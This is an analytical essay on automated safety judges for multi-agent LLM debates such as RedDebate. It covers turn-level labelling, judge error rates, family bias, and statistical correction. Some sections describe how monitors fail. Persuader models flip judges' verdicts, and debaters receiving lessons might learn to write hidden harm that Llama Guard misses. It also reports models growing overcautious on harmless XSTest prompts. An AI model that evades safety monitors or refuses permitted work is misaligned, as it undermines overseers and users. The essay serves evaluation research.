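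A judge that reads a turn with its history can catch both problems, but it may blame the wrong debater. The third debater only mentioned a hedge, but would be flagged because that remark completes the plan. The judge might also flag a harmless turn because of earlier unsafe text, such as a refusal that comes right after two other debaters have given attack instructions. The judge's prompt should therefore specify that the history is only context and that the verdict applies to the newest turn.

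A judge that labels the whole debate can flag the parcel plan without attributing it to any one debater. But it may overlook one unsafe turn among eight safe ones. Researchers also can't tell from a flag which debater or round caused it, so they can't measure whether the debaters became safer from one round to the next, which is usually the reason for running the debate.

Judging only the final answer makes sense for a product that hides the debate from users, but it misses everything the debaters wrote and later withdrew, as in the SQL debate.

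### Opening answers, final answers and early stopping

Asad and colleagues published round-by-round error rates for three large models that debated HarmBench prompts. They show how much the choice of round can matter:

| Debater | Opening answers | Second round | Final answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek R1-685B | 28.3% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 12.6% |
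| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

DeepSeek R1 looks nearly as safe as Gemini when only final answers are judged, but its error rate is more than three times as high when all answers are judged. Both results are correct. The first is relevant to someone who sees only the outcome of the debate, and the second to someone who can read the transcript.

Final answers don't always look safer than opening ones. When Asad and colleagues replaced the Llama debater with its base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions, the unsafe share of its answers rose from 33.8% in round one to 43.3% in round two, then fell to 38.8% in round three. In *Amplified Vulnerabilities* (2025), Qi and colleagues scored turns and final answers separately and found that debate systems can be more vulnerable to attack than single models.

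Ending a debate as soon as all the debaters give safe answers in the same round could save money, but it could also miss debaters that turn unsafe later. On HarmBench, this rule removed 1,686 of 3,600 answers, nearly half. Llama and Phi often opened with short, cautious answers and then wrote unsafe ones as the discussion went on. This happened most often in the Devil–Angel format, and less often but sooner with the Socratic agent.

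Stopping early therefore loses unsafe turns that RedDebate could have learned from. When Asad and colleagues rebuilt the debaters' text memory without the lessons from the missing rounds, the error rate rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. This increase is small, and it measures the loss only indirectly because the error rate counts unsafe answers in later debates, not the unsafe turns that early stopping removed.

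The stopping rule also depends on the judge. Llama Guard has an estimated sensitivity of 61% and an estimated false-alarm rate of 6%. If one of three opening answers is unsafe, a judge with those rates would pass all three about 34% of the time (0.39 × 0.94²). The debate would then end with an unsafe answer in it and no flag.

Early stopping can also make debaters look worse, because it mostly removes safe turns. Suppose the judge would have flagged 1,000 of the 3,600 answers, or 28%. If none of the 1,686 removed answers were flagged, the flagged share would rise to 52% even though no debater had behaved differently. Average error rates from full debates therefore aren't comparable with those from debates that stopped early.

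### Rules for combining turn labels

The strictest rule counts a debate as unsafe if the judge flags any turn, and the most lenient does so only if the judge flags every turn. Other rules require at least two flags, or flags on a majority of turns. RedDebate uses the strictest rule to decide when to write a lesson, but its headline error rate is an average over all turns.

The any-turn rule suits cases where one unsafe turn is enough to do damage, but it multiplies false alarms. Take a debate with nine safe turns and a judge that wrongly flags 6% of safe turns. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

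1 − 0.94⁹ ≈ 43%

So the judge would wrongly flag about 43% of completely safe debates, even though it correctly labels 94% of safe turns. The next table compares this rule with two others, using the same false-alarm rate and a sensitivity of 61%.

| Rule | Flags a debate with no unsafe turns | Flags a debate with one unsafe turn | Flags a debate with three unsafe turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 43% | 76% | 96% |
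| At least two flags | 10% | 27% | 75% |
| At least five flags | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

Requiring two flags removes most of the false alarms, but it also misses nearly three quarters of the debates with a single unsafe turn. A majority rule is almost useless here, because a debate with three unsafe turns out of nine can reach a majority only if the judge also flags safe turns. The 76% in the first row also overstates how well the judge detects unsafe turns. In about 15% of debates with one unsafe turn, the judge misses that turn and flags a safe one, and the debate still counts as correctly flagged.

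RedDebate also combines labels in pairs to compute an "agreement rate", the share of a debater's consecutive answer pairs that go from unsafe to safe. Asad and colleagues treat this rate as a sign that debate is working, but judge errors can raise it too. If a debater is always safe, the judge wrongly flags 6% of its answers, and errors are independent, then 5.6% of its pairs (0.06 × 0.94) will look like corrections. In standard HarmBench debates, the reported agreement rates were 7.1% for Phi and 8.5% for Llama, so some of those apparent corrections may be judge errors.

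### What happens when errors aren't independent

The 43% depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms on different turns are independent. If a false alarm on one turn always came with false alarms on the other eight, the judge would wrongly flag only 6% of safe debates. At the other extreme, if no debate had more than one false alarm, it would wrongly flag 54% (9 × 6%).

The judge probably flags between 6% and 43% of safe debates, because turns in the same debate resemble one another. Suppose 90% of safe debates are easy, with a 2% false-alarm rate per turn, and the other 10% are full of attack-like vocabulary, with a 42% rate. The average per-turn rate is still 6%, but the judge wrongly flags about 17% of the easy debates and 99% of the hard ones, or 25% overall.

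RedDebate contains some evidence of this clustering. In one group of debaters, GPT-OSS-20B answered HarmBench prompts almost entirely with brief refusals, and Llama Guard flagged only 1.4% of its turns in standard debates. Llama Guard therefore rarely flags short refusals by mistake, so its false alarms probably fall mostly on longer safe turns.

The number of lessons is more informative, since the system writes one for each debate with a flagged turn. To build one type of memory, Asad and colleagues took 120 HarmBench debates and got 68 lessons, so the judge had flagged something in 57% of them. From 700 CoSafe debates they also got 68 lessons, or 10%. (The identical counts may be a coincidence.)

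Without memory, the same debaters had overall error rates of 21% to 29% on HarmBench and 4.5% to 6.5% on CoSafe, depending on the debate format. If each of these debates had nine labels, as the debates with this memory did, and flags occurred independently, at least 88% of the HarmBench debates and 34% of the CoSafe debates would have contained one or more flags. The actual shares were much lower, so the flags must have been concentrated in fewer debates.

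Much of this clustering is real, because some prompts are more likely than others to produce unsafe answers. But if the judge's false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 6%, it would have flagged at least 43% of CoSafe debates even if every debater had said nothing unsafe. It flagged about 10%, so its false alarms either cluster strongly or are rarer on CoSafe than on HarmBench.

### One set of responses, three unsafe rates

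RedDebate compares rules for combining labels most clearly on responses that models wrote without debating. Asad and colleagues had three models independently answer each HarmBench prompt three times, then combined each model's three labels for a prompt in three ways. The "best" rule counts a prompt as unsafe only if all three responses are unsafe, the "worst" rule counts it as unsafe if any response is, and the "average" rule takes the share of unsafe responses.

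| Rule | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 32.3% | 34.0% | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| Average | 44.4% | 36.7% | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Worst | 53.5% | 42.2% | 63.5% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 ranks safest of the three models under the best rule and least safe under the worst rule, while Qwen ranks least safe under the best rule and safest under the worst. Qwen's three responses to a prompt usually get the same label, whereas DeepSeek's are mixed on about a third of prompts. The average is the relevant measure for a user who asks once, but the worst rule becomes more relevant if a user can keep asking until a model produces something unsafe.

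These labels also cluster by prompt. If each response had a 42.8% chance of being unsafe regardless of the prompt, the worst rule would label about 81% unsafe and the best rule about 8%. The observed rates, 53.1% and 32.4%, are much closer together.

The choice of rule can change how helpful debate appears. In debates with the Socratic agent, the same three models had an error rate of 28.9%, averaged over turns. The fair comparison is therefore with their average for independent responses, 42.8%, which is 13.9 points higher. Asad and colleagues also recommend the average for this purpose. Comparing the 28.9% with the best-rule figure for independent responses would reduce the difference to 3.5 points, while comparing it with the worst-rule figure would increase it to 24.2 points.

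The number of responses also affects the rates. Adding responses can never lower the worst-rule rate or raise the best-rule rate, so an any-turn rate from a nine-turn debate is not comparable with one from a 15-turn debate. With five responses per prompt, the published worst-rule rate is 53.6% and the best-rule rate is 29.7%. DeepSeek's results for three and five responses are identical under all three rules, which is unlikely unless someone reused the earlier figures.

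### One unsafe turn in a long record

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole transcript doesn't need a rule for combining turn labels, but it has to detect the unsafe turn. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested this on spoken dialogues. The study started with 100 harmless dialogues of three to ten turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to add one of eight kinds of harm at one of five levels of severity, and speech software converted the new turn to audio. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each with one altered turn.

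The judges scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Ivry and Watanabe define "sensitivity" as the average drop in score from the original dialogues to the altered ones, at the severity level where that drop is smallest. It is not the share of unsafe dialogues that a judge catches. They also measured how much this drop changed when the altered turn came last instead of first.

| Judge and input | Smallest average drop in score | Average difference between first and last position |
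|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, transcript only | 0.457 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcript only | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcript and audio | 0.231 | 0.294 |

Llama reacted most strongly to unsafe turns, but its reaction depended heavily on where the turn came in the debate. When Qwen2-Audio read only the transcript, it reacted about half as strongly, and position made hardly any difference. Adding the audio left its average reaction almost unchanged but made position matter ten times as much. The last column gives only the size of the position effect, so it doesn't show whether early or late turns were easier to miss.

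The exact values are doubtful because the paper is inconsistent. Another of its tables lists a drop of −0.015 for Qwen2-Audio from the transcript alone, which would mean that at some severity level the altered dialogues looked slightly safer than the originals.

Five human raters labelled 100 altered dialogues and 60 originals without knowing which turn had changed or whether any had. On average they recognised 97% of the altered dialogues, and 90% of those at the mildest level, which the instructions describe as "barely noticeable". They also flagged 15% of the originals, so people too raise false alarms when asked for one verdict on a whole dialogue.

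Ivry and Watanabe recommend scoring turn by turn when consistent results matter. This is probably good advice for debates, although a threat in a chat about cars stands out more than an unsafe answer in a HarmBench debate, where every turn discusses the harmful request. A judge that scores the whole transcript could miss the one bad answer among several similar ones, or flag nearly every debate because of its subject. A researcher could run the same experiment on debates by replacing one turn of a completely safe debate with an unsafe one and moving that turn through all nine positions.

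### How much history to include

A judge that labels single turns still needs some context. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful comparison of different amounts, but the detector it tests, GradSafe, is unusual because it computes a score instead of generating a verdict. GradSafe pairs a user's message with the reply "Sure" and calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. These changes tend to point in a similar direction for unsafe requests, so a message gets a high score if its changes point that way.

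The researchers scored one user turn at a time, then groups of up to seven consecutive turns, then all the user turns together. When there were several groups, they gave the conversation the highest group score, which applies the any-turn rule to scores.

They compared 537 multi-turn attacks written by people with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They also tested 149 successful attacks that an automated method had built up gradually. The table shows the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random WildChat conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

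| User turns scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B | Automated attacks, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| Two | 0.787 | 0.564 | 0.365 |
| Three | 0.761 | 0.573 | 0.305 |
| Seven | 0.736 | 0.555 | 0.301 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.316 |

With Llama, more context made the detector worse on human-written attacks. Even in conversations with seven or more user turns, scoring one turn at a time gave 0.862, while scoring everything together gave 0.741. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless turns diluting the signal from the few unsafe ones. But with Qwen, the full history did best. All the Qwen results are close to guessing, so this is weak evidence for long context, but it shows that the advantage of short context may not carry over to other models.

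The automated attacks fooled GradSafe for a different reason. Their user turns sounded calm and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies. GradSafe doesn't read those replies, so giving it more user text wouldn't help. A debate judge does read them, so it shouldn't fail in the same way, but it can still miss harm spread across several turns if it reads each one alone.

The study also found that a cut-off can fail on conversations unlike those used to choose it, a problem that applies more directly to debates. When the detector read three turns at a time, a cut-off chosen with the help of polite, artificial conversations wrongly flagged 8.7% of them but flagged 90.9% of WildChat conversations. Some WildChat conversations do contain attack-like text, but far too few to explain the difference. Debate researchers should choose a cut-off using safe debate turns, including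 ones that discuss attacks in order to prevent them, rather than ordinary chat. They should also check it at each debate length, because longer debates produce more scores and so tend to have a higher maximum score.

### Fifty-one replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used a setting closer to debate. One copy of a model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, and another copy answered. Llama Guard 4 labelled each message. The shorter conversations contained six replies and the longer ones 51. For each model and prompt, the researchers ran 2,500 of the longer conversations. These are the shares of replies labelled safe:

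| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In RedDebate's results for large models, later answers were safer than opening ones. Here they were much less safe, probably because the other speaker was pushing for harm. A judge that read only the first reply would therefore miss nearly all of the unsafe content. But with a 6% false-alarm rate per reply and independent errors, the any-turn rule would wrongly flag 96% of conversations with 51 safe replies.

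Salmani and Lewis also warn that Llama Guard may label a message safe when it pursues a harmful goal through indirect wording, references to earlier messages or innocent-looking follow-up questions. After the first 30 to 40 messages, Llama Guard labelled roughly half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the replies continued to get less safe. The user may have become milder while earlier concessions kept influencing the replies, or may only have become less explicit because both sides already knew what the conversation was about.

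Adding the conversation history could help a judge understand such messages, but it could also distort the labels. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly hostile conversation may influence a judge that reads all of it. If Llama Guard became stricter as the record grew, part of the decline in the table would come from the judge rather than the models. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing labels with and without the full conversation, but they report no results, and no human checked the labels.

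Debate researchers could run that comparison on a sample of turns by having the judge label each one with and without the earlier turns, then having people check the turns where the two labels differ. If the judge flags a turn only when it sees the earlier ones, the turn may be harmful in a way that isn't clear on its own, or it may be harmless and flagged because of an earlier turn.

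## Can the judge stay independent of the debate it reads?

Keeping a judge out of a debate is much easier than keeping it independent of the debaters' training and of the results it measures. RedDebate's judge, Llama Guard, writes no turns, but it belongs to the same model family as one debater in each of the two main groups. Its flags also determine which lessons the debaters receive before it scores them again. The published results don't show that either connection distorts the error rates, but they can't rule it out.

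"Independent" can refer to the judge's role (it takes no part in the debate), its origin (it shares no model family or training with the debaters) or its influence (its verdicts don't shape the debaters that it later scores). The two judges that Asad and colleagues tried have different weaknesses:

| Independence | Llama Guard | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Takes no part | Asks the questions in Socratic debates and joins one test as a fifth debater |
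| Origin | Same family as Llama-3.2-3B in one group and a Llama-based DeepSeek model in the other | Different family from all six main debaters |
| Influence | Its flags trigger the lessons | Its verdicts trigger nothing, but it writes the lessons |

Replacing Llama Guard with GPT-4o-mini would therefore solve one problem but create another, because GPT-4o-mini would be scoring debates it had helped to steer. Its moderation prompt also includes an instruction to block any response that breaks a rule in the debaters' memory, so its definition of an acceptable turn would change as the memory grew. Scores from before and after the lessons wouldn't be comparable.

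### Reading an argument and being argued with

Llama Guard reads only finished debates, so no debater can reply to its verdicts. This protects it, because judges change their verdicts far more often when someone argues with them.

The best evidence comes from *Jagged Judges* (2026), in which Meta researchers tested nine general models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Opus, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok-4.1 with and without reasoning. The study included no guard models or debates. The judges labelled items from six datasets, three of which concerned safety, and the researchers mostly chose borderline items.

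The first three tests should not have changed a judge's verdict. One repeated the same input, one added a string of random characters that the judge was told to ignore, and one swapped the order of two opposing arguments. None reworded the input, because a small change of wording can alter what a safety policy means. Averaged over the three tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

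Next, they challenged each verdict once, using four scripted approaches that ranged from mild doubt to a false claim that other reviewers disagreed. GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. A judge's resistance to meaningless changes didn't predict its resistance to argument. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest judge in the first set of tests but the fourth easiest to move under sustained pressure.

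Finally, they kept up the pressure for ten turns, either with scripts or with another model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. These are the shares of safe/unsafe verdicts that had changed by the end, averaged over the nine judges:

| Safety dataset | Scripted challenges | Adaptive persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 18–29% | 70% |
| AEGIS | 21–33% | 79% |
| HH-RLHF | 14–44% | 74% |

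The last column counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. One persuader alone seems to have changed about 55% of two-way verdicts across all six datasets. The study's headline range of 25–71% for scripted challenges is also higher than the table's figures, because it matches only the strongest script's results and includes subjects other than safety.

Choosing borderline items made the scripted challenges look more effective. On an ordinary sample from WildGuard, the scripted challenges changed only 12–20% of verdicts, while the adaptive persuaders still changed 70%.

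When judgements changed, safe/unsafe verdicts moved more often towards unsafe, while scores from 1 to 5 moved more often towards safe. *Jagged Judges* suggests that a score can become lenient gradually, whereas a two-way verdict has to change all at once. Pressure could therefore cause one judge to raise false alarms and another to miss harm.

Most changes made the verdict worse (56–63% under scripted challenges and 70% under adaptive ones), so arguing with these judges was a poor way to correct them. This doesn't show that the challenges worked better against correct verdicts than against incorrect ones. If a judge starts out right on 60% of items and then reverses its safe/unsafe verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be for the worse.

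The 2–9% result is the most relevant to a judge like RedDebate's, although Llama Guard could be more or less stable than these general models. The larger figures matter for a judge that has to answer a critic or hear appeals against its moderation decisions.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models respond differently to an argument when it is addressed to them directly. A model answered a multiple-choice question, then either received another model's conflicting answer as a user's follow-up or saw both answers side by side and was asked which was more accurate. Models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a follow-up. They were also more likely to accept a challenge that included detailed reasoning, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

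A judge can be swayed by a debate even if it only reads it. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave judges factual questions along with misleading cues, such as appeals to authority or to popular opinion. DeepSeek-V3 was right only 50.5% of the time when the cue was an appeal to authority. Debates often contain similar cues, such as when one debater calls its attack instructions educational or another thanks everyone for a responsible discussion.

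Researchers could measure how much another debater's opinion sways the judge by starting with debate turns that people have already labelled, then adding a later turn in which another debater calls the content safe or dangerous. The correct label for the original turn would stay the same, so any consistent change in the judge's label would come from the added opinion. Showing the judge one turn at a time would prevent this influence but also remove useful context.

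### A judge from the debaters' own family

Llama Guard could be too lenient towards Llama debaters for two reasons. It might favour a familiar style of writing, or similar training might have left both models poor at recognising the same kinds of unsafe content. In the second case, Llama Guard would pass an unsafe turn for much the same reason that the debater wrote it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a conflict of interest when a model evaluates safety-filtered versions of itself or a close relative. The size of the problem in practice remains unclear. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured favoritism in general quality scores, after allowing for how good the answers were. GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. This is mildly reassuring about Llama Guard, although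 it has had extra training and gives safety labels instead of quality scores.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested safety labels and found no sign that judges treat models from their own family differently. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled turns by eight models playing mental health counsellors. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of the turns by GPT-3.5, which is related to GPT-4o-mini, and 61.9% of the turns by Gemini 2.5, which is related to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. That difference is well within chance variation.

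*MHSafeEval* predicted that family bias would raise agreement on the OpenAI model, but the bias would more plausibly lower agreement. If GPT-4o-mini passed harmful turns by GPT-3.5 and the Gemini judge flagged them, the two judges would disagree. Agreement would also fall if the Gemini judge were lenient towards Gemini 2.5. Agreement was higher on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 than on the other six models, which makes a large bias less likely. But agreement also depends on how many turns are easy to label, so this is weak evidence. A better test would check whether GPT-4o-mini's leniency relative to the Gemini judge is greater on GPT-3.5's turns than on those of unrelated models.

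RedDebate's error rates show no simple pattern of favouritism toward Llama-based models. In standard HarmBench debates, Llama Guard flagged the Llama debater least in the first group (21.3%, against 27.9% for Phi and 37.2% for Mistral). In the second group, it flagged the Llama-based DeepSeek model most (40.1%, against 29.0% for Gemma and 35.1% for Qwen). These rates can't show whether the judge is biased, because the debaters may differ in safety, and a model could have the highest error rate in its group and still benefit from a lenient judge.

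Asad and colleagues recognise that automatic judges can be biased, and they present their human check as a response. But they don't report the judge's errors separately for each debater. Even if they did, the sample would be so small that only a very large bias would be visible. Dividing the estimated 66 unsafe turns equally among three debaters would leave 22 each, and a sensitivity of 61% measured on 22 turns has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

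Choosing a judge from a different model family is still sensible, although it doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Chain-of-Models* found that a second judge from the same family recovered only part of the accuracy lost to misleading cues, and that the best choice from another family depended on the cue. *Jagged Judges* compared which kinds of challenge swayed each model. Grok-4.1 Reasoning and GPT-5.2, which are from different families, had very similar weaknesses (a correlation of 0.86), while the two Gemini models were much less alike (0.32).

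In the same study, models were better at persuading a closely related model than at persuading models from other companies. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 62% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's verdicts, compared with 47% of the verdicts of models from other companies. The figures were 72% and 62% for GPT-5.4 persuading GPT-5, and 55% and 36% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning persuading Grok-4.1. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with the models being related, because Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5 were easy to persuade in general. That explanation fits Grok-4.1 less well, because it was about as steady overall as the average model from another company.

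### When the judge's flags shape the debaters

RedDebate's feedback loop is probably a bigger threat to its results than family bias. After the debaters receive their lessons, Llama Guard scores them again, and RedDebate counts any drop in flags as an improvement in safety.

Debaters can reduce the number of flags by writing less harmful content or by writing harmful content that Llama Guard doesn't recognise. Suppose they initially write 100 unsafe turns. Llama Guard flags the 60 that contain open attack instructions but misses the other 40, which hide the harm better. Only the flagged turns trigger the lessons, and the debaters stop writing open attack instructions.

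| | Before the lessons | After: open instructions become safe answers | After: half become hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe turns | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Unsafe turns flagged | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Real reduction in unsafe turns | – | 60% | 30% |
| Reduction measured by Llama Guard | – | 100% | 100% |

In the middle case, the debaters have received no lessons about harm that the judge misses, but they haven't learned to avoid the judge. In the last case, they have partly learned to avoid its flags. Llama Guard's count is zero in both cases, so its labels alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

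The last case seems less likely in RedDebate than in a system that rewards debaters directly for unflagged answers. RedDebate doesn't reward them for passing Llama Guard, and it never searches for wording that Llama Guard would miss. It gives them written lessons, and a lesson against giving attack steps under an educational disclaimer could reduce hidden harm as well. One form of memory adds relevant lessons to the debater's prompt. Another adjusts the debater's parameters after every ten lessons so that it becomes more likely to reproduce them. Both put much less pressure on a debater to evade the judge than a direct reward would.

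A third form of memory turns the lessons into guardrails, which reject a matching prompt before the debater can answer it. Evasion seems very unlikely with guardrails, because a rejection contains no hidden instructions. Guardrails also produced some of the lowest error rates. In Socratic debates on HarmBench, the rate fell from 21.0% to 3.6% in the first group and from 28.9% to 0.2% in the second.

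Combining prompt lessons with parameter training reduced the first group's error rate from 21.0% to 6.1%, but this result is harder to interpret. If the debaters had remained just as unsafe, Llama Guard's sensitivity would have had to fall from about 61% to about 18% to produce this drop, ignoring false alarms. This kind of feedback seems unlikely to cause such a large fall, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

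Asad and colleagues argue that noise in the judge can't explain the gains on HarmBench. They are right about random errors, which would affect debates with and without memory alike. But the loop could create an error that grows as the debaters change, and their argument doesn't cover that.

The human check can't show whether Llama Guard still agreed with people once the debaters had lessons, because the paper doesn't report whether the debaters in the checked debates had memory. The flag rate can't show whether they did either, because Llama Guard flagged about 17% of the checked turns, between the 21.0% for Socratic debates without memory and the 15.2% for those with prompt lessons.

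Asad and colleagues gave Qwen the HarmBench lessons and tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection of more difficult adversarial prompts. Its error rate fell from 41.5% to 6.5%, so the lessons did more than help Qwen remember particular HarmBench prompts. But the researchers name no judge other than Llama Guard, and Qwen could have learned something about Llama Guard that also worked on the new prompts.

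False alarms can also enter the loop. If Llama Guard flags a safe turn about database defence, GPT-4o-mini will have to explain a mistake the debater didn't make, and the debaters may learn to avoid the subject. XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, offers some evidence of overcaution. Mistral answered 59.6% of these prompts without refusing when prompt lessons and parameter training were combined, down from 73.6%, and Phi's rate fell from 80.8% to 72.8%. Llama's rose slightly, and most other forms of memory had little effect or improved the results. Asad and colleagues suggest that the combined memory makes some models too cautious, but this effect hasn't been separated from that of false alarms.

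To test whether the lessons teach evasion, people should label turns from debates with and without memory, in random order and without seeing Llama Guard's verdicts. If the debaters are learning to avoid flags, Llama Guard will catch a smaller share of the unsafe turns written with memory. The sample must be large because unsafe turns are probably rare. If 5% of the turns written with memory are unsafe, finding 50 unsafe ones would take about 1,000 turns, which would be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 61% to 30%.

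A cheaper experiment would use a second judge whose flags never trigger lessons. If Llama Guard's error rate fell from 21% to 6% while the second judge's fell only from 20% to 15%, the debaters would probably have learned something specific to Llama Guard. If both fell by the same amount, the improvement would be more credible, but the two judges might still be missing the same harm.

### Can a second judge catch the first judge's mistakes?

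*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that other judges can be very poor at this. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and under several kinds of adversarial pressure, and collected single responses. People scored 6,642 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They scored the model's willingness to help, not whether its instructions would work.

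The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label the rest. Each hired labeller first had to pass a ten-question quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers about whether a response was harmful 95% of the time.

The study then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. It gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. In the main comparison of models and types of pressure, half of the responses were harmful, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

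Accuracy varied with the subject, the kind of pressure and the model that wrote the response. On direct requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on those from the larger Gemma model. Moving the cut-off couldn't fix the low accuracy. When JailJudge scored Llama-3.1-8B's responses, a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the kind of pressure.

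These results look devastating, but the choice of responses explains part of them. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. By the human labels, only 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22%, really were. (The paper accidentally swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.)

An exact copy of StrongREJECT would flag every response in this collection, so it would be right on exactly 50% of a balanced sample, even if it were excellent on ordinary responses. Any judge that makes similar mistakes would also score close to 50%. The study is strong evidence that the four judges were bad at correcting StrongREJECT's false alarms, but it doesn't show that they guess on ordinary text, and it can't show whether they would catch harm that StrongREJECT missed.

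The judges shared many mistakes. One was right 59% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on responses that the other three had all mislabelled. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, its accuracy would have stayed near 59%. Part of the reason may be that HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 are both based on Llama models.

The study also offers the closest evidence on RedDebate's feedback loop. Some of the study's procedures used a judge's scores to choose or improve the output. In one comparison, the procedure that seemed to produce the most harmful content had triggered many false alarms, and it produced the least once the researchers corrected for them. RedDebate's lessons instead push towards fewer flags, so the equivalent problem would be missed harm. But this kind of exploitation is less likely in RedDebate because it doesn't generate many versions of a turn and keep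 the one with the best score.

The near-chance accuracy doesn't necessarily hold for debates. RedDebate's human check covered both flagged and unflagged turns, and by the rebuilt counts, about 73% of Llama Guard's flags were correct, compared with 22% of StrongREJECT's. The debaters also received HarmBench's prompts without added adversarial pressure, so their writing was probably less distorted.

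Some of the difficulties carry over to RedDebate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, smaller models' responses were slightly harder for the judges to label, and RedDebate's main debaters are small. The cutoff on the human rating scale also falls between an indirect refusal and partial help with heavy warnings, and many debate turns are close to that cutoff. RedDebate's results on WildJailbreak need the most caution because they combine adversarial prompts with lessons triggered by the same judge, and there are no human labels to check them against.

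## How do judge errors change the reported safety results, and can they be corrected?

Missed unsafe turns make debaters look safer than they are, and false alarms make them look more dangerous. In RedDebate's HarmBench results, the misses probably matter more. If Llama Guard's estimated error rates hold there, about 59% of answers were unsafe without debate and 27% with Socratic debate, rather than the reported 38.7% and 21.0%. The correction is simple algebra, but it requires the judge's error rates on the text in question, which nobody has measured precisely for debates.

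### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Call the true share of unsafe turns p, the judge's sensitivity s and its false-alarm rate f. The judge flags a share s of the unsafe turns and a share f of the safe ones, so the flagged rate q is

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Rearranging gives the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. Most papers write it with specificity, which is 1 − f, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the form above and assumes that s is greater than f, meaning the judge does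 better than chance.

The next table shows what a judge with s = 0.61 and f = 0.06 would report.

| True unsafe rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 18.3% | 4.2% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 36.6% | 2.4% | 39.0% |

The reported unsafe rate is too high when fewer than about 13% of turns are unsafe and too low when more are. The reported difference between two methods is always smaller than the true difference, because it equals the true difference multiplied by s − f, which is 0.55 here. If debate reduced the true unsafe rate by 20 points, the reported reduction would be 11 points.

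### RedDebate's rates after correction

The values 0.61 and 0.06 come from the counts rebuilt from Asad and colleagues' human check. For the first group of debaters (Mistral, Llama and Phi), they give

without debate: (0.387 − 0.06) / 0.55 ≈ 59%

with Socratic debate: (0.210 − 0.06) / 0.55 ≈ 27%

The reduction grows from 17.7 points to about 32. The 21.0% is an average over all three rounds, including the opening answers that debaters wrote before reading each other's answers, so the final answers were probably safer than that figure suggests.

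The formula also helps settle which class the human check treated as "positive". If it was "unsafe", s would be 0.94 and f would be 0.39, and the corrected rates would be −1% and −33%. A judge that flags 39% of safe turns and 94% of unsafe ones should flag at least 39% of any collection, but this judge flagged only 21% of turns in the Socratic debates. Rounding in the published percentages could lower f to about 30%, which is still too high. Those values therefore can't hold for the Socratic debates, which supports reading "positive" as "safe".

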